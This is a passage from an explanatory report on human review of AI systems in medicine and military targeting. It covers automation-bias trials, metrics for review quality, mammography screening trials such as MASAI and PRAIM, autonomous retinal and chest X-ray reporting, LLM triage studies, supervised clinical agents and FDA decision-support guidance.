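Having a system explain itself may not help reviewers see when its reasoning is bad. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour and colleagues (2023) asked 457 American clinicians to diagnose written cases of acute respiratory failure. The clinicians were right 73% of the time on their own, and advice from a deliberately biased model cut their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. When the model also highlighted the parts of the X-ray behind its answer, accuracy was still 9.1 points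 below the starting level. The 2.2-point improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

One reason, Sánchez suggests, is that most explanations of this kind come from a separate method that runs after the prediction and only approximates the model's calculation. Different methods can give contradictory explanations of the same answer. These explanations may therefore make a wrong answer more convincing without making it easier to detect. Written explanations carry a similar risk. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites research by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations from a language model made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained a fair number of errors.

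Citations seem more promising, since a doctor can open the source and check it. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians in dermatology each answered 16 questions, first alone and then after seeing a language model's answer with its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

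Physicians were more likely to abandon a right answer when the model's wrong answer came with convincing sources. When a physician had been right and the model was wrong, the physician kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases if none of the citations seemed to support the model, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did. The samples are small, and the physicians judged the citations themselves, so some may have found a source persuasive because they already believed the model's answer. Even so, a citation protects against error only if the reader notices when it doesn't support the claim. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports more generally that people defer to software more as its output becomes harder to verify.

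### Identifying aircraft

Military reviewers face a similar problem with less time and fewer ways to check. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified an aircraft, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. Those who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. People with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this overreliance levelled off among those who knew the most. A short introduction to AI might therefore lead wary reviewers to trust it too much.

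In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) gave the same test to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. The cadets were less prone to automation bias than 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Military education may be the reason, but cadets differ from other people in many ways, and only 45% of those invited completed the survey. Answering an online questionnaire is also very different from identifying an aircraft that may be about to attack.

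Reviewers can also reject correct advice. According to Kahn and colleagues, the combat system of the American cruiser *Vincennes* correctly identified Iran Air Flight 655 as a civilian airliner in 1988, but the crew overruled it under extreme stress and shot the aircraft down.

### Trials of faulty language-model advice

The most direct recent evidence comes from trials in which researchers planted errors in a language model's advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and was free to consult or ignore ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate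 errors.

Physicians who received sound advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, while those whose advice contained planted errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. Their first-choice diagnoses were right 90.5% and 76.1% of the time, respectively. These figures average over all six cases, so if the errors did not affect the other three, the effect on the faulty cases was about twice as large. The gap appeared even though consulting the model was optional. About 70% of physicians did so, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest for doctors.

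The course didn't make the physicians immune. It may still have helped, but as Sánchez points out, the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course helped.

A second trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a remedy in 2026. Seventy-two AI-trained physicians worked through six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which again contained errors in three cases. Half the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test and, for each recommendation, a score and a traffic light based on ratings from three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

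This is one of the few remedies supported by randomised evidence, but that evidence is for errors inserted by researchers. Other models may readily spot those errors, yet share the ones a model makes naturally. The light would then show green when the reviewer most needs a warning.

Reviewers can also fail to benefit from advice that is better than their own judgment. Sánchez describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians scored a median of 76% on difficult cases with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) found a similar pattern in 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two working alone. Combining them tended to help when people were better than the AI at the task and to hurt when the AI was better.

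These averages weight every mistake equally. A reviewer who slightly lowers average accuracy may still be worth having if she stops the few errors that would kill someone. But the results show that adding a person to an accurate system does not always make it more accurate.

### Rare errors and fading skill

As a system improves, its reviewers get less practice at finding errors. Suppose a careful check takes five minutes and always catches an error. If 2% of proposals are wrong, a reviewer spends just over four hours checking for every error she finds. If 0.1% are wrong, she spends about 83 hours, or two working weeks. A reviewer who approved everything without checking would still be right 99.9% of the time, and might not hear about a mistake for months.

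Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. A more accurate system can therefore let more errors through. If errors fall from 20 to 5 per 1,000 but the share that reviewers catch falls from 90% to 50%, the number that get through rises from 2 to 2.5. How far that share falls depends on the task. In the galaxy experiment described earlier, people did worse on the common type of image rather than the rare one.

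Long reliance may also weaken the skill reviewers need for checking. Sánchez found only one study with direct evidence of this, by Budzyń and colleagues (2025). Four Polish centres had introduced software that points out possible polyps during colonoscopy. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without the software in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. Nineteen experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 after.

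The drop of six percentage points is large enough to matter to patients, and it remained after statistical adjustment. But the study was not randomised. Once the software was available, the patients examined without it may have differed from the earlier ones, and the two periods fell at different times of year. Three months is also too short to show whether any loss lasts. The doctors may have lost skill, or they may have paid less attention when the software they were used to was off.

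The software does help while it is on. In a randomised trial of 685 patients that Sánchez cites, it raised the share with a detected adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%. A hospital that always has it available might accept some loss of unaided skill, but one that expects doctors to notice the software's mistakes or take over when it fails has to protect that skill.

### Design answers and their evidence

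The most natural defence against the system's influence is to have the reviewer judge the case before seeing the system's answer. The evidence that this reduces over-reliance is preliminary, according to *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, which reports that performance on face-matching tasks dropped steeply when the AI was wrong.

*From Tool to Teammate* reports a randomised trial in medical diagnosis that compared having the AI give the first opinion with having it give the second. Clinicians scored 85% when the AI went first and 82% when it went second, which was not a significant difference. Those using conventional resources scored 75%. On final diagnoses and next steps, seeing the AI first was better by 8.9 points. But the AI alone scored 87%, so anything that encouraged clinicians to follow it was likely to raise their scores. The trial is therefore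 much weaker evidence about which order catches more errors when the AI is wrong.

Recording a judgment before seeing the AI's answer doesn't stop a reviewer from changing her mind, either. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study recorded their own answers first, then gave up correct ones for well-cited wrong ones. The AI's answer also has to be independent of the reviewer's. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) tested language models on 61 cases, both alone and after expert or misleading input from a clinician. A model that has read the doctor's opinion may simply repeat it, so each should reach a view without seeing the other's.

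In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, two or three radiologists decided on each mammogram without seeing the AI's opinion. If they cleared a woman whom the AI would have recalled, a panel of senior radiologists reviewed the mammogram with the suspicious areas marked. The AI could not make the first readers less careful, because they never saw its all-clears. The procedure takes extra work, since people still read every image, and it can add recalls but can't remove unnecessary ones.

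Requiring reviewers to give reasons has weaker support. RSNA, a society of radiologists, reports Dratsch's view that people are less prone to automation bias if they feel accountable for their decisions. But *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) cites a 2014 controlled trial in which cognitive forcing strategies, which make doctors pause and consider alternatives, did not reduce bias in diagnosis. An organisation that asks for reasons should do so when reviewers accept a proposal as well as when they reject one. Otherwise disagreeing takes more effort than agreeing, and tired reviewers will agree. A reason should also cite evidence from the case, because "the system recommended it" shows only that the reviewer read the recommendation.

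Planting known errors among the real proposals is a good way to measure how well reviewers catch errors, and every trial of faulty advice described above depended on it. It may also keep reviewers alert, but this is less clear. Lyell and Coiera's finding gives some reason to expect this effect, since planted errors make the system seem less reliable, but they studied automation that really did vary in accuracy. The planted errors must resemble natural ones, and the organisation needs a dependable way to remove any approved ones before they reach a patient or a weapon.

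Rotation can mean moving tired reviewers to other work or regularly giving them cases to review without AI. Moving tired reviewers makes sense given how much radiologists' accuracy varied over a single morning in the study described earlier. Regular practice without AI might preserve skill, and it would at least reveal a decline. The Polish study gives a reason to try this but did not test it.

A limit on cases per hour can be calculated from the time a careful check takes. If a check takes six minutes, a reviewer can do at most ten an hour. If she is given twenty, she might check ten properly and accept the rest, which would reduce a 90% catch rate to 45%. Sharma and colleagues report the World Health Organization's view that adding AI to overburdened clinics without adjusting workloads will not produce meaningful oversight. A limit helps little if reviewers spend the extra minutes on something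 else, but no training can make up for having only seconds to decide, as some reports allege happens in military targeting.

### Measuring the quality of review

Organisations often cite the override rate, the share of proposals that reviewers reject or change, as evidence that people are really checking. The rate is easy to collect, but very different reviewers can produce almost the same one. The table shows four hypothetical reviewers of the same 1,000 proposals, 20 of which are wrong.

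| Reviewer | Errors stopped | Correct proposals blocked | Override rate | Errors let through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 20 | 0 | 2.0% | 0 |
| Careful | 18 | 29 | 4.7% | 2 |
| Influenced by the system | 10 | 29 | 3.9% | 10 |
| Rejects at random | 1 | 46 | 4.7% | 19 |

The careful reviewer and the one who rejects at random have the same override rate. The perfect reviewer has the lowest rate, so a manager might mistake her for someone who approves everything. A low rate can mean that the system is accurate or that reviewers aren't checking its output. Vigilant reviewers, a poor system or unjustified distrust can all produce a high one. Sánchez suggests studying override rates as a safety indicator but says they still need validation. The rate alone can't show whether review is good, but a sudden change in it is worth investigating.

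Reviewers' responses to good and bad advice are better measured separately. Chanda and colleagues found that when physicians were initially wrong and the model was right, they adopted its answer 64.3% of the time. When they were initially right and the model was wrong, they kept their own answer 64.6% of the time. A reviewer who always defers would score 100% on the first rate and zero on the second, and one who always ignores the system would do the reverse. To calculate these rates, an organisation has to record the reviewer's initial judgment, the system's answer, the final decision and, once it is known, the correct answer.

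Cases where the physician is right and the model is wrong are scarce. Chanda and colleagues' study had only 48 among 736 decisions, so the true rate of resisting bad advice could plausibly be anywhere from 51% to 78%. A more accurate system would produce even fewer such cases, which is the strongest reason for planting errors. Even then, a reviewer who catches 18 of 20 planted errors could have a true catch rate of about 70% to 97%. A service may need to combine results from many reviewers or several months before it can tell good review from mediocre review.

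Planted errors cover only the mistakes someone thought of, so the organisation should also trace real harm back to the review and ask whether the reviewer could have seen the problem. It should count the correct proposals that reviewers blocked and how long people waited as a result, or reviewers will learn that rejecting everything is safe. Regular tests without the system show whether reviewers are keeping their unaided skill. Auditors should also check what happened after a sample of rejections, because an error that a reviewer catches still does harm if the patient gets the dose or the payment stops anyway.

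## Clinical systems: screening, symptom advice and supervised treatment

The best medical evidence on triage by software comes from breast screening, because researchers have followed participants in a large randomised trial long enough to count the cancers that screening missed. Evidence on language models that advise patients is newer and weaker, and developers ran many of the studies of their own supervised systems.

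### MASAI and the cancers found between screenings

In MASAI, the Swedish trial described earlier, a risk score determines whether one or two radiologists read a mammogram. The trial's first report covered 80,000 women. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) gives results for all 105,915 women in the analysis. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) adds the trial's main outcome, the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one.

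| | AI-supported reading (53,043 women) | Standard double reading (52,872 women) |
|---|---|---|
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Consensus meetings | 2,023 | 1,958 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |

Radiologists using the software found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. The time saved may differ from 44%, because the trial counted readings but did not time them.

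The interval-cancer result is less decisive than the press coverage suggested. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced fewer missed cancers, with 82 interval cancers against 93. The ratio between the two rates was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so the data are consistent with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The investigators had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%, and the upper end of the interval falls just inside that limit. The result is good evidence that halving the readings did not make screening much worse, but it doesn't establish that women had fewer missed cancers.

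In the table, the software group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer found afterwards. Because the women were randomly assigned, both groups should have had about the same number of cancers to begin with. The other 65 could be cancers that standard reading would have found at the next round or that would never have caused harm, and part of the difference could be due to chance.

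The types of cancer give some support to each of the first two explanations. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive, and the software group had no more low-grade in situ cancers than the comparison group. Those are the kind most likely to be harmless. But 33 of the 53 extra invasive cancers were grade I, which usually grow slowly. Results from the next screening round would help settle the question, because early detection should leave fewer cancers to find then.

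Sensitivity, the share of all cancers that screening catches, was 80.5% with the software and 73.8% without it. But it is calculated by dividing the number of cancers found at screening by that number plus the interval cancers (338 out of 420 with the software), so finding harmless cancers would raise it too.

Radiologists often overrode the software's alarms. Hernström and colleagues report that it flagged 655 examinations as extra-high risk, and that radiologists recalled only 38.9% of these women, although they had been told to recall them unless the alarm was obviously false. Recalling all of them would have added about 400 women and increased total recalls by more than a third. Whether every dismissal was right depends on how many of those 400 women later developed cancer.

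The MASAI investigators also deliberately used the software to influence radiologists. They showed them the risk score before reading began, hoping to make them readier to clear low-risk images and slower to clear high-risk ones, an effect they call a "beneficial bias". The experiments on automation bias described earlier show the danger in this, but the overall effect in MASAI seems to have been good. The trial can't show whether the score, the marks on suspicious spots or the reduced reading produced the gain, because all three were introduced together.

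The trial's sixteen radiologists, nearly all with more than five years' screening experience, used one AI product and one make of mammography machine. Swedish charities and public bodies paid for the trial, not the software's maker. Many Swedish regions have begun to adopt the method, according to Lund University. Regions that have less experienced readers, or that already recall far more women, should be more cautious about expecting the same results.

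### PRAIM and the choice to use AI

The German PRAIM study tested a different arrangement on a larger scale, covering 461,818 women at 12 sites. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, by Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, describes the process. Two radiologists still read every mammogram, and if either found it suspicious, a consensus conference decided on recall.

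The software labelled 56.7% of the examinations "normal" in the radiologists' worklist and provided a safety net for those it rated most suspicious. A radiologist first read such an examination without help. If she judged it unsuspicious, an alert marked the suspicious region and prompted her to reconsider, and she could accept or reject the suggestion. This follows the principle of judging before seeing the software's answer, but only for examinations without a "normal" label, because that label was visible from the start.

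In the group that used the software, radiologists saw the safety-net alert for 2,233 examinations and accepted it for 1,077. The accepted alerts led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, about 12% of all the cancers found in that group. The other radiologist might have caught some of those 204 cancers without the alert.

Radiologists also overruled the normal label on 8,032 examinations and sent them to a consensus conference. The conference recalled 1,905 of the women, 20 of whom had cancer. That is 95 recalls for each cancer, compared with fewer than three for the safety net.

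PRAIM's main weakness is that radiologists chose, for each examination, whether to use the AI viewer. An examination counted as AI-supported if at least one of its two readers used it. The two groups therefore differed from the start. For example, the software labelled 59.4% of examinations normal in the AI group and 53.3% in the other. Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this by weighting the data so that they compared the same reader teams on examinations the software had classified the same way.

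| | AI group, unadjusted | Control group, unadjusted | AI group, adjusted | Control group, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 6.0 | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls per 1,000 women | 44.5 | 38.4 | 37.4 | 38.3 |
| Recalled women who had cancer | 14.5% | 15.6% | 17.9% | 14.9% |

The adjustment more than doubles the gain in detection and reverses the other two comparisons. It may well be right, since teams that recall many women could also have been keener to use the software. But the conclusion that AI found more cancers without more recalls depends on this adjustment. A radiologist might also have switched viewers because of something in the image that is not reflected in her team or the software's classification, and the weights would not correct for that.

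The researchers checked for such hidden bias with a placebo analysis, in which AI should make no difference. They found a difference of only 0.8%, but the confidence interval ran from −9.9% to 11.6%, so the analysis can't rule out a bias about two thirds as large as the 17.6% gain in detection.

The extra cancers were also of a different kind from those in MASAI. After adjustment, detection of ductal carcinoma in situ, which has not spread beyond the milk ducts, rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 women. Detection of invasive cancer rose only from 4.8 to 5.2, which could be due to chance. Some in situ cancers never become dangerous, so PRAIM is weaker evidence than MASAI that women will benefit. Its results also don't include interval cancers.

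The normal label seems to have affected how long radiologists looked. Their median reading time was 16 seconds for examinations labelled normal, 30 seconds for unlabelled ones and 99 seconds for those with a safety-net alert. Images labelled normal are probably easier, so faster reading may be a sensible use of time, but readers could also have relaxed. The study can't distinguish the two explanations because it recorded times only when radiologists used the software.

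Employees of Vara, the German company that makes the software, were among the study's authors. Eisemann and colleagues note that Vara monitored the software's predictions live and could update the algorithm during the study. This resembles how a hospital would use such a product, but the company's involvement makes independent replication more important here than for MASAI.

### Results that no clinician reads

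Eisemann and colleagues also calculated that if nobody had read the examinations labelled normal, detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, and recalls 15% lower. But among the roughly 155,000 women in the AI group whose examinations were labelled normal, radiologists found 20 cancers that would have been missed. That count excludes any cancers that the radiologists also missed. A clinic that stopped reading these examinations would also lose its quickest way of learning that a label was wrong.

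Some systems already work without a person interpreting the images. In autonomous screening for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness, a staff member at an ordinary clinic photographs the patient's eyes. The software then either refers the patient to an eye specialist or advises another test in 12 months. If the photographs are too poor to judge, it gives no result, and the clinic has to retake them or refer the patient.

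The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised the first such system, IDx-DR, in 2018. Abràmoff and colleagues (2018) tested it on 900 patients in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices*. It detected 87% of the patients with more than mild retinopathy and correctly cleared 91% of the rest. The system's maker, which Abràmoff had founded, paid for the trial.

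Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 patients with diabetes, of whom 100 have retinopathy. At those rates, the software refers 87 of them, along with 81 people who don't have it. A specialist examines all 168 and soon identifies the 81 false alarms. The other 13 patients with retinopathy go home with an all-clear that no clinician has checked. If they return for their annual test, the software has another chance to detect the disease, which is a reasonable safeguard because retinopathy usually develops slowly. Annual testing protects less well against other eye diseases, such as glaucoma, because the software tests only for retinopathy.

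Chest X-rays are harder to clear automatically because they can show many different diseases. ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, received European certification in 2022 to report X-rays on its own when it classifies them as normal with high confidence. A radiologist reports the rest.

Plesner and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, ran AI software on stored chest X-rays from 1,529 patients at Danish hospitals. It could have cleared 120 of the 429 normal X-rays, or about 8% of the total workload. It would also have cleared 10 of the 1,100 abnormal ones. That is only 0.9% of the abnormal X-rays, but one in 13 of the 130 cleared. The second proportion was high partly because most of the patients had abnormal X-rays, and it would be much lower in a healthier population.

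The software did better than ordinary practice. The radiologists' original reports had missed about 28% of the abnormal X-rays, though many of the abnormalities were minor. A hospital could therefore reasonably argue that the software's all-clears are safer than its own. But it would need random checks to show this remained true, since nobody would otherwise look at the X-rays the software had cleared.

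### Language models that advise on urgency

A person who asks a chatbot about chest pain is also going through triage, usually without a clinician. If the chatbot tells her to wait and see, only she can review that advice, and she asked because she didn't know what to do.

Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026) independently tested ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's service for health questions. Clinicians wrote 60 short cases, and the researchers presented each in 16 versions that varied details such as the patient's sex and race. The service had to choose among four levels of care, from staying at home to going to an emergency department. It recognised textbook emergencies such as stroke, but it under-triaged 51.6% of emergencies, advising less urgent care than the patient needed. In borderline cases, it was more likely to recommend less urgent care if a relative or friend had played down the symptoms.

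The 51.6% figure comes from very few cases. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs the 60 cases and describes their answer key. Emergency care is an acceptable answer in 28 cases, but in 24 of them, seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours is also acceptable. That leaves four clear emergencies. If each had 16 versions, there would be 64 answers, and 33 out of 64 is 51.6%. The failures are alarming, but they come from about four clinical situations and don't show how often the service would fail in emergencies generally.

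The form of the question can also affect accuracy. An earlier replication, summarised by Fraile Navarro and colleagues, gave several leading models an asthma emergency 25 times under each condition. GPT-5.2 and two Gemini models were right between 0% and 24% of the time when they had to reply with a single letter, but every time when they could answer in their own words. Two Claude models showed no such difference. Across all cases, natural conversation improved accuracy only from 63.6% to 70.1%, so the format explains only some of the failures.

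Fraile Navarro and colleagues examined three small models whose internal activity can be inspected to find where the difference arises. They kept each case's clinical text identical and changed only whether the model had to choose a letter. They then trained a simple classifier to predict, from the model's internal activity while it processed the case, whether emergency care was an acceptable answer. The classifier scored between 0.95 and 1.00 under both formats, where 0.5 is guessing. This information was harder to recover just before the model chose a letter.

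The models therefore seem to have encoded the urgency of the case but used that information differently when choosing a letter. This evidence is correlational, and the researchers leave open whether other differences arise earlier. Free text improved accuracy by 16.7 percentage points in the smallest model but reduced it by 10 points in a larger model of the same family. Changing a test's format can therefore make a model look better or worse, and neither result necessarily reflects its true ability.

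Part of the difference is that free text allows conditional advice. One model told a patient to go to an emergency department if her blood pressure was above 180/120, and to a clinic the same day if the upper figure was between 140 and 180. For someone with a blood-pressure monitor at home, that may be better advice than any one of the test's four lettered options. It also defers the decision until someone supplies a missing fact, which a model can't do when it has to choose one of those options.

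### Settling on an answer too early

Most triage tests give the model a complete description of the case, but a triage nurse has to gather the facts. In *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence in Sequential Clinical Triage*, Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, on conversations between nurses and patients. Each model assigned one of five urgency levels after the first four turns, which contain the patient's main complaint, and again at four later points. The researchers scored agreement with the correct level on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and penalised larger mistakes more heavily.

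The models scored between 0.59 and 0.70 when given complete written records. Every model scored lower at every point in conversations based on the same records, and giving the models more of the conversation did not help. Deleting the opening turns changed the models' answers, but deleting later turns, which contained vital signs and medical history, hardly changed their scores.

Claude and GPT still picked out warning signs from the later turns, and found more in the urgent cases. But in the four models whose answer probabilities were visible, the correct level became less likely as the conversation went on. Srirag and colleagues conclude that the models extract the evidence but fail to combine it into a decision.

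In another experiment, the models could either assign a level at each point or wait for more of the conversation. Most assigned one a quarter or half of the way through the turns after the main complaint. Three emergency clinicians who read 50 of the same conversations usually waited longer. They scored between 0.89 and 0.94, compared with 0.295 for the best model.

The experiment shows that the tested models missed something experts could see, since both read the same text. But the gap between their scores isn't a reliable forecast for a hospital. Language models wrote the 50 conversations from records whose urgency level was already known, which may have made the right level unusually easy for an expert to recognise. The clinicians' near-perfect scores would be surprising in a real emergency department.

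Delaying a model's rating would probably not be enough, since the models did no better at the end of the conversation than after four turns. They scored higher on written records, so a nurse could instead enter the complaint, vital signs and history in separate fields, and the model could rate the completed record. Adding a second model as a check would help little, because the six models' ratings agreed with each other more than with the correct answer, and a majority vote among them did not improve as the conversations went on.

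### Four designs with a clinician in charge

Other developers keep a clinician between the software and the patient, although not always at the same step.

| System | What a clinician can stop | When | Who ran the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Consult, Kenya | Any of the software's suggestions | Before the clinician continues with the visit | OpenAI, which supplied the model, and Penda Health |
| Guardrailed AMIE | The diagnosis and treatment plan | Before the patient receives any individual advice | Google, the developer |
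| Sentinel, United States | An alert about a patient at home | Before anyone acts on the alert | AnsibleHealth, the developer |
| Prescription renewal, Utah | A renewal | Before the prescription goes to a pharmacy, in the first stage | Doctronic, the developer, under an agreement with the state |

AI Consult checks the clinician's decisions, reversing the usual arrangement in which a clinician checks the software's. At Penda Health, a chain of primary-care clinics in Nairobi, it reads the clinician's notes during the visit and responds in one of three colours. Green means it found no problem. Yellow offers advice that the clinician may ignore, and red marks a possible danger that she must look at before continuing, though she can still reject the advice. Because she writes down her own view first, the software has less chance to influence it.

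*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) compared clinicians with and without the system over 39,849 visits to 15 clinics. Physicians who reviewed a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had it. However, the reviewers judged written notes, and software that comments on notes may improve the notes more than the care. Patients' reports of whether they had recovered did not differ significantly between the two groups. Staff also received coaching before the study to persuade them to act on the alerts, so a clinic that only installed the software might see less benefit.

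Google's guardrailed AMIE interviews patients but may not give them individual medical advice. After the interview, it writes a summary, a proposed diagnosis and plan, and a draft message to the patient. A physician reviews these, edits them if necessary, and decides whether to send the message. If the physician never answers, the patient gets no advice. That is a safe default for a minor complaint but not for a stroke, so the interview needs a faster route for emergencies.

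In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Vedadi and colleagues (2025) tested this arrangement on 60 simulated cases with actors as patients. AMIE took better histories and proposed better diagnoses and plans than nurse practitioners, physician assistants and primary-care physicians who also had to withhold advice during the consultation. Clinicians don't normally work this way, so the comparison may have understated their ability. The study shows that interviewing and deciding can be separated, but a study with simulated cases can't show how many harmful plans a busy physician would approve.

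### An agent that watches patients at home

Remote monitoring has a longer record, which shows how much its benefit depends on the people who respond to alerts. Kim, Kung and colleagues (2026) note in *From Days to Minutes* that several large trials of home monitoring for heart failure found no overall benefit, partly because staff received too many alerts. A later trial, TIM-HF2, had physicians available day and night who could change patients' medicines, and it reduced deaths by 30%. The benefit disappeared within a year of the service ending.

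Kim and colleagues wanted to provide this kind of attention more cheaply. Their agent, Sentinel, uses Claude Opus 4.6 to assess each reading of blood pressure, blood oxygen or weight that a patient sends from home. It looks up the patient's diagnoses, medicines and recent hospital visits, then assigns one of four levels. These call for contact within 60 minutes (emergency), contact within 24 hours (urgent), review within 14 days, or no action. A clinician can dismiss a needless alert, but nobody has a reason to look at a reading that the agent marks as needing no action.

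The researchers ran the agent on 500 past readings and compared its answers with the majority view of three clinicians for the 467 readings that had one. It caught 23 of 24 emergencies and 92 of the 104 readings that the clinicians thought needed contact within a day. It rated 38 readings as less urgent than the clinicians did and 105 as more urgent.

A simple set of fixed thresholds caught more, 102 of the 104, but raised 148 false alarms compared with the agent's 52. The agent therefore missed ten more patients who needed prompt contact, but raised 96 fewer false alarms. It may still be the better choice if staff would otherwise stop responding to alerts, as the studies of alarm fatigue suggest, but not if the clinic has enough staff to answer every one.

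Even the agent's alerts could overwhelm a small team. It classed 56 of the 467 readings as emergencies, and the clinicians agreed with 23 of those. At that rate, a service receiving 1,000 readings a day, the volume Kim and colleagues use to estimate costs, would get about 120 emergency alerts daily, each with a one-hour deadline. The agent takes a median of 94.5 seconds per reading, so nearly all of the delay would come from the people who have to call.

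Kim and colleagues also report that the agent caught 97.5% of emergencies while individual clinicians caught 60%. For this comparison, they judged each clinician against two colleagues. But each clinician's result depends on five to nine emergencies, and the clinicians often disagreed about what counted as one. All three clinicians chose the same level for only 43% of readings. They spent a median of 7 to 28 seconds on each reading, although they had no time limit. They might have been more careful if a real patient had depended on the answer.

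Two physicians re-examined the 17 readings that the agent had rated at least two levels above the majority, and eventually concluded that none was a clear over-reaction. However, they could read the agent's full reasoning as they judged, which may have influenced them. They did not re-examine the 38 readings that the agent had rated too low, so the review could only improve the agent's record.

AnsibleHealth built Sentinel, paid for the study and supplied all the data. The agent's ratings did not affect any patient's care, so the results don't yet show that acting on its alerts would help patients live longer or spend less time in hospital. They do justify a trial in which clinicians act on the alerts.

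### Renewing prescriptions in Utah

Utah's pilot, the earlier example of graduated autonomy, goes furthest in removing the clinician. It began in January 2026 under a state programme that relaxes some rules for companies testing AI. Doctronic's software asks questions of a patient who already takes one of about 190 common medicines, and can then renew the prescription. The list excludes controlled drugs such as opioids.

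A physician reviews the first 250 prescription renewals in each class of medicine before they go to a pharmacy. After that, the software can renew prescriptions in that class on its own, and it refers uncertain cases to a physician. The human check changes from approval of every renewal to deferral of some, so a physician sees a renewal in time to stop it only if the software refers it.

The limit of 250 gives modest protection. By the calculation used earlier for reducing review in stages, 250 renewals without a serious error would show with 95% confidence only that the serious error rate is below about 1.2%. A class with 10,000 renewals a year could still have more than 100 serious errors. A rate that high seems unlikely, since a doctor has already prescribed the medicine and most renewals are routine. The danger is that something has changed since the doctor prescribed it, such as the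 patient's kidneys failing or a new drug interacting with the old one, and 250 cases may include very few such patients.

Doctronic has reported that its software's treatment plans matched those of physicians in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases. This is the company's own figure, and it is for a different task from renewals. It also measures agreement, so a mistake that the software and the physician both made would count as a success. The more useful results from Utah will be how often physicians rejected a renewal in the first stage and how many patients were harmed in the later stages.

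### What the FDA expects a clinician to be able to check

American law excludes some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device, so the FDA's device requirements don't apply to it. The FDA explains the four conditions for this exclusion in *Clinical Decision Support Software*, guidance it revised in January 2026. The software must not analyse medical images or certain signals and patterns. It must work with medical information about a patient or general medical knowledge, and it must support the recommendations of a healthcare professional. The professional must also be able to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that she doesn't have to rely primarily on the software.

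The last condition resembles the knowledge requirement discussed earlier. The FDA recommends that developers explain in plain language what the software is for, which patient data it uses, how it reaches its recommendations and how well it has performed in testing. The software should also tell the clinician when important patient information is missing or unusual.

Software intended for time-critical use is less likely to qualify for the exemption. A clinician who has to act at once may not have time to check even a full explanation, and the FDA considers automation bias more likely under such pressure. Software for emergencies therefore generally still counts as a medical device, and the FDA can require evidence about it before hospitals use it.

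The 2026 revision also relaxed the FDA's expectation that exempt software would generally offer a list of options. The FDA now says it does not intend to enforce device requirements against software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate, as long as the software meets the other conditions. The software then doesn't have to pad a list with bad options, but a clinician who sees one answer has less to prompt her to think of another.

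Under these conditions, the mammography, retina and X-ray software all count as devices because they analyse images, however carefully a radiologist reviews their output. A chatbot that advises patients directly can't use the exemption either, because the exemption covers only software for professionals. A tool like AI Consult might qualify in the United States, at least for decisions that aren't urgent.

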